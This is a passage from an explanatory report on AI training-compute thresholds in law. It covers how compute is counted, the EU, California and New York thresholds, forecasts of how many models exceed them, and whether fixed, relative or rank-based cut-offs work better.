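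The measurements also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The sample of test text was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

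Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives the numbers for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 is at 0.902. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. The loss figures therefore don't reflect whatever compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on o1 and o3.

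### What counts as training compute

Even a company with complete records has to decide which compute to count. The usual total is pretraining plus post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that this total may cover a shrinking share of what makes a model capable.

Compute estimates for reinforcement learning can depend heavily on whether they include generation. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training on those attempts takes about 6 more. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the total. If the model generates eight equally long attempts for each one the developer trains on, generation takes 16 FLOP for every 6 used for training, or 73% of the total.

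Epoch AI's definition allows estimates from either chip-hours or training updates. For reinforcement learning, the two can differ widely, because chip-hours normally include the compute used for generation and a count of training updates does not. It is similarly unclear whether to count the compute for AlphaGo Zero's simulated games. Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN reports.

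Synthetic data is training text generated by another model. If that model has ten times as many parameters as the new one, generating a token takes over three times as much compute as training on it once. Epoch AI's total covers pretraining and fine-tuning, so it probably leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. If that compute were included, a developer that trained many models on the same text would have to decide how to divide it among them.

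A similar question arises with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distills it into a small one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model falls just short of the mid-2025 bar on its own compute, but would rank near the top if the large model's compute also counted. Distillation can also make benchmark-based estimates of compute too high, because the small model scores better than its own training compute would suggest.

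Epoch AI counts a base model's compute toward any model built directly on it, so every variant has at least as much compute as its base. If variants counted as separate models, ten fine-tuned versions of Grok 4 would fill the top ten and raise the bar to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI avoided this by counting all variants of a model as one.

Variants are becoming harder to distinguish from new models. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and then adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the next version. The new version could count as a separate model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with both versions taking places in the top ten, or it could replace the original and leave the number of models unchanged.

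## How does a moving bar compare with fixed thresholds in law?

Lawmakers have so far written compute thresholds as fixed numbers, mainly 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The top-ten bar passes a fixed threshold when the tenth model above that threshold comes out. In June 2025, the bar was about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above both European thresholds but still below the American one of 10^26.

### The thresholds and their status

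| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Guidelines to the EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In use | European Commission |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force | European Commission, by delegated act |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 | State legislature |
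| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety protocols and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 | State legislature |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 | Commerce Secretary, while it applied |

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models but gives no compute figure for identifying them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model normally counts if it used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about that much compute. A model above the threshold doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below it still does. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission can revise them without new legislation.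 Its consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, which it raised tenfold within three months.

The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold and presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

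The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026) requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let a smaller training run produce the same abilities, while better hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes large runs common. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim was to keep singling out the most advanced models, which is a relative goal even though the threshold is a fixed number.

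The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

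California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its 10^26 threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model above the threshold and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

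President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### How a fixed threshold ages

The compute needed to rank among the ten largest AI models rose above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP before any developer had to comply with that threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the only model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list to have reached 10^25 FLOP. Four had done so by December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, and well over ten by August 2024, when it entered into force. By mid-2025, just before the first duties applied, there were 33, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22.

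The same calculation for 10^26 is a projection. The bar of June 2025 had to rise by a factor of 2.9 to get there:

months needed = 12 × ln 2.9 / ln (growth factor per year)

If the compute needed to rank among the ten largest models grew 5x a year from June 2025, it would have crossed 10^26 FLOP 8 months later, in February 2026. At 4.2x a year it would have crossed in March, and at 3x in June. Starting from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also plausible for June 2025, makes each date three to four months earlier.

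The bar was probably still below 10^26 in December 2026, given what Anthropic has disclosed about its models. If so, it has grown by less than about 2.1x a year since June 2025, and all these dates were too early.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). The medians are 165 and 81. Their method has three steps:

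1. Project the total compute used for AI. They assumed growth of about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4x and the 6.3x growth in training compute in Epoch AI's data.
2. Assign part of it to training models for release. They used 40% for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for the two years after that.
3. Divide this among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. They let the largest model take between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.

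Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run from hardware spending, chip prices and performance, and training time. It then assumed that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18% annually, and that their compute would be distributed below the largest run's as it had been in the past. In its low scenario, investment stalls and only three models a year use at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. In its high scenario, the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year use at least a tenth of the largest model's compute.

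The forecasts for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP are:

| Date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median (low to high scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The bar has reached 10^26 once ten models are above that level, so both median forecasts put the crossing around the start of 2026, close to the projection above. This agreement isn't strong evidence, because both teams extrapolated from the same database.

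Later counts, though incomplete, are lower. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 became the third in July 2025. In the second-hand figures for mid-2026, the eighth-largest model is at about 4 × 10^25, so at most seven models with estimates could have been above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Undisclosed models could make up the difference, but the medians of 24 and 30 now look too high. An earlier forecast was also too high. In April 2024, Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4x a year would take the largest models past 10^26 that year, but Grok-3, the first known model to pass it, came out in February 2025.

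The forecast for 10^25 has held up better. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of the year.

Kumar and Manning also counted new models within one order of magnitude of the largest so far. Their median stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, largely because of their assumptions. If the largest model takes 16% of a year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it take 90%, together they use 5.6 times as much as the largest model. If they average 0.4 times its compute, there are 14 of them, however fast total compute is growing.

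The historical counts varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 for 2020 to 2023. The figure of 14 to 16 also covers a single year, whereas the 165 models above 10^25 are a running total. It is fairer to compare the 14 to 16 with the roughly 48 models that the median projections imply will pass 10^25 during 2028.

### Fixed number, distance or rank?

A law could use a fixed number, a distance from the record (such as a tenth of the largest model's compute) or a rank. Grok-3 is a good test of the three because it used about nine times as much compute as the previous record holder, Gemini Ultra. By the time xAI released it, 18 other models with estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were already out. The table shows how many of those 18 each rule would have covered, if it applied to every model still on the market:

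| Rule | Cut-off before Grok-3 (FLOP) | Cut-off after Grok-3 (FLOP) | Covered before | Covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 18 | 18 |
| Within a factor of ten of the record | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 18 | 1 |
| Ten largest | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10 | 10 |

Under the distance rule, one company's release would have removed 17 of its competitors' models from regulation. The rank rule would have changed nothing, because GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 had the same estimated training compute and tied for tenth place.

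Only a rule based on rank can cap the number of models it covers, provided models drop out when larger ones displace them. If models stay covered permanently, just as they keep Epoch AI's "frontier" label, the total still grows, though more slowly than under a fixed compute threshold.

The total matters because regulators have limited staff. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25, or about two for each person. The real workload is probably smaller, since developers don't offer every model in the EU.

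**Predictability.** With a fixed threshold, a developer knows before training whether the law will apply, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. A moving bar is less certain. It can only rise as new models come out, so a run planned below today's bar will stay below it, but a run planned above it may be overtaken before training ends. Suppose a company starts a six-month run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the bar is at 3.4 × 10^25. If the bar grows 5x a year, it will be at 7.6 × 10^25 when the model is finished, and the company will have prepared for rules that don't apply.

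Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the cut-off for three months at a time. That would help with release dates, but the largest training runs last about 100 days, so the cut-off could still change during a run.

A developer can check whether its model crosses a fixed threshold using only its own records. Under a moving bar, it also needs figures that rivals keep secret. A distance rule sets the cut-off relative to the largest model, so any error in that model's compute figure carries over fully to the cut-off. A rank depends on more models, which makes it less sensitive to one bad estimate but more vulnerable to missing estimates.

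The EU combines a relative threshold with a fixed fallback for companies that modify other developers' models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant fixed threshold instead.

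A regulator could get around the secrecy by collecting compute figures in confidence and publishing only the cut-off. The EU's notification duty, which applies above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, could supply some of these figures, and a regulator might use them to set a higher, moving threshold.

A model above a fixed threshold stays in scope, but under the other two rules it can drop out when someone else trains a larger one, even though its own abilities haven't changed. That is reasonable if the concern is that the newest models have abilities nobody has studied, but not if the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a larger competitor doesn't make the model any safer. A law could avoid the problem by deciding only once, at release, whether a model is in scope.

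### Is compute a good enough proxy?

These rules all assume that training compute indicates which models need attention. In her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones, and extra computation while a model answers can improve its results without adding to its training compute. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments used compute thresholds anyway, she preferred ones that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

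Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also writing in 2024, defended compute as a first filter. It correlates with capability, and a developer can calculate it with little effort before training, when the model can't yet be tested. In their view, a threshold should be used to select models for closer examination, and the necessary precautions should depend on what that examination finds. The European Commission takes a similar position in its guidelines, calling compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

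A filter can tolerate false alarms, because further checks can clear a harmless model. Misses are more serious, and GPT-5 shows how they can happen. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute. According to Epoch AI's model database page *GPT-5*, the model ranked first of 136 on a general capability index at release.

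Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With newer reasoning methods, a model could perform equally well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Total training cost would fall by a factor of about nine. If compute falls in proportion, the reduction is nearly as large as the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

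GPT-5 may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If that is right, the highest-ranked model in the world was outside the definition that California adopted the following month. But the estimate is imprecise. In its later article on GPT-5, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest a higher figure.

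Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is stronger evidence for Hooker's objection, because some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities with less than 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 threshold meant to catch the most capable models therefore misses some of them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is much less likely to miss them, but it also covers many more models.

Better algorithms complicate the case for letting a threshold rise with the bar. Epoch AI cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Over two years that compounds to a factor of 3 to 28, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could match one from 2024 that used between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. If the EU raised its threshold to follow the largest models, it could exempt models from its strictest rules even though they were more capable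 than any that existed when the AI Act became law.
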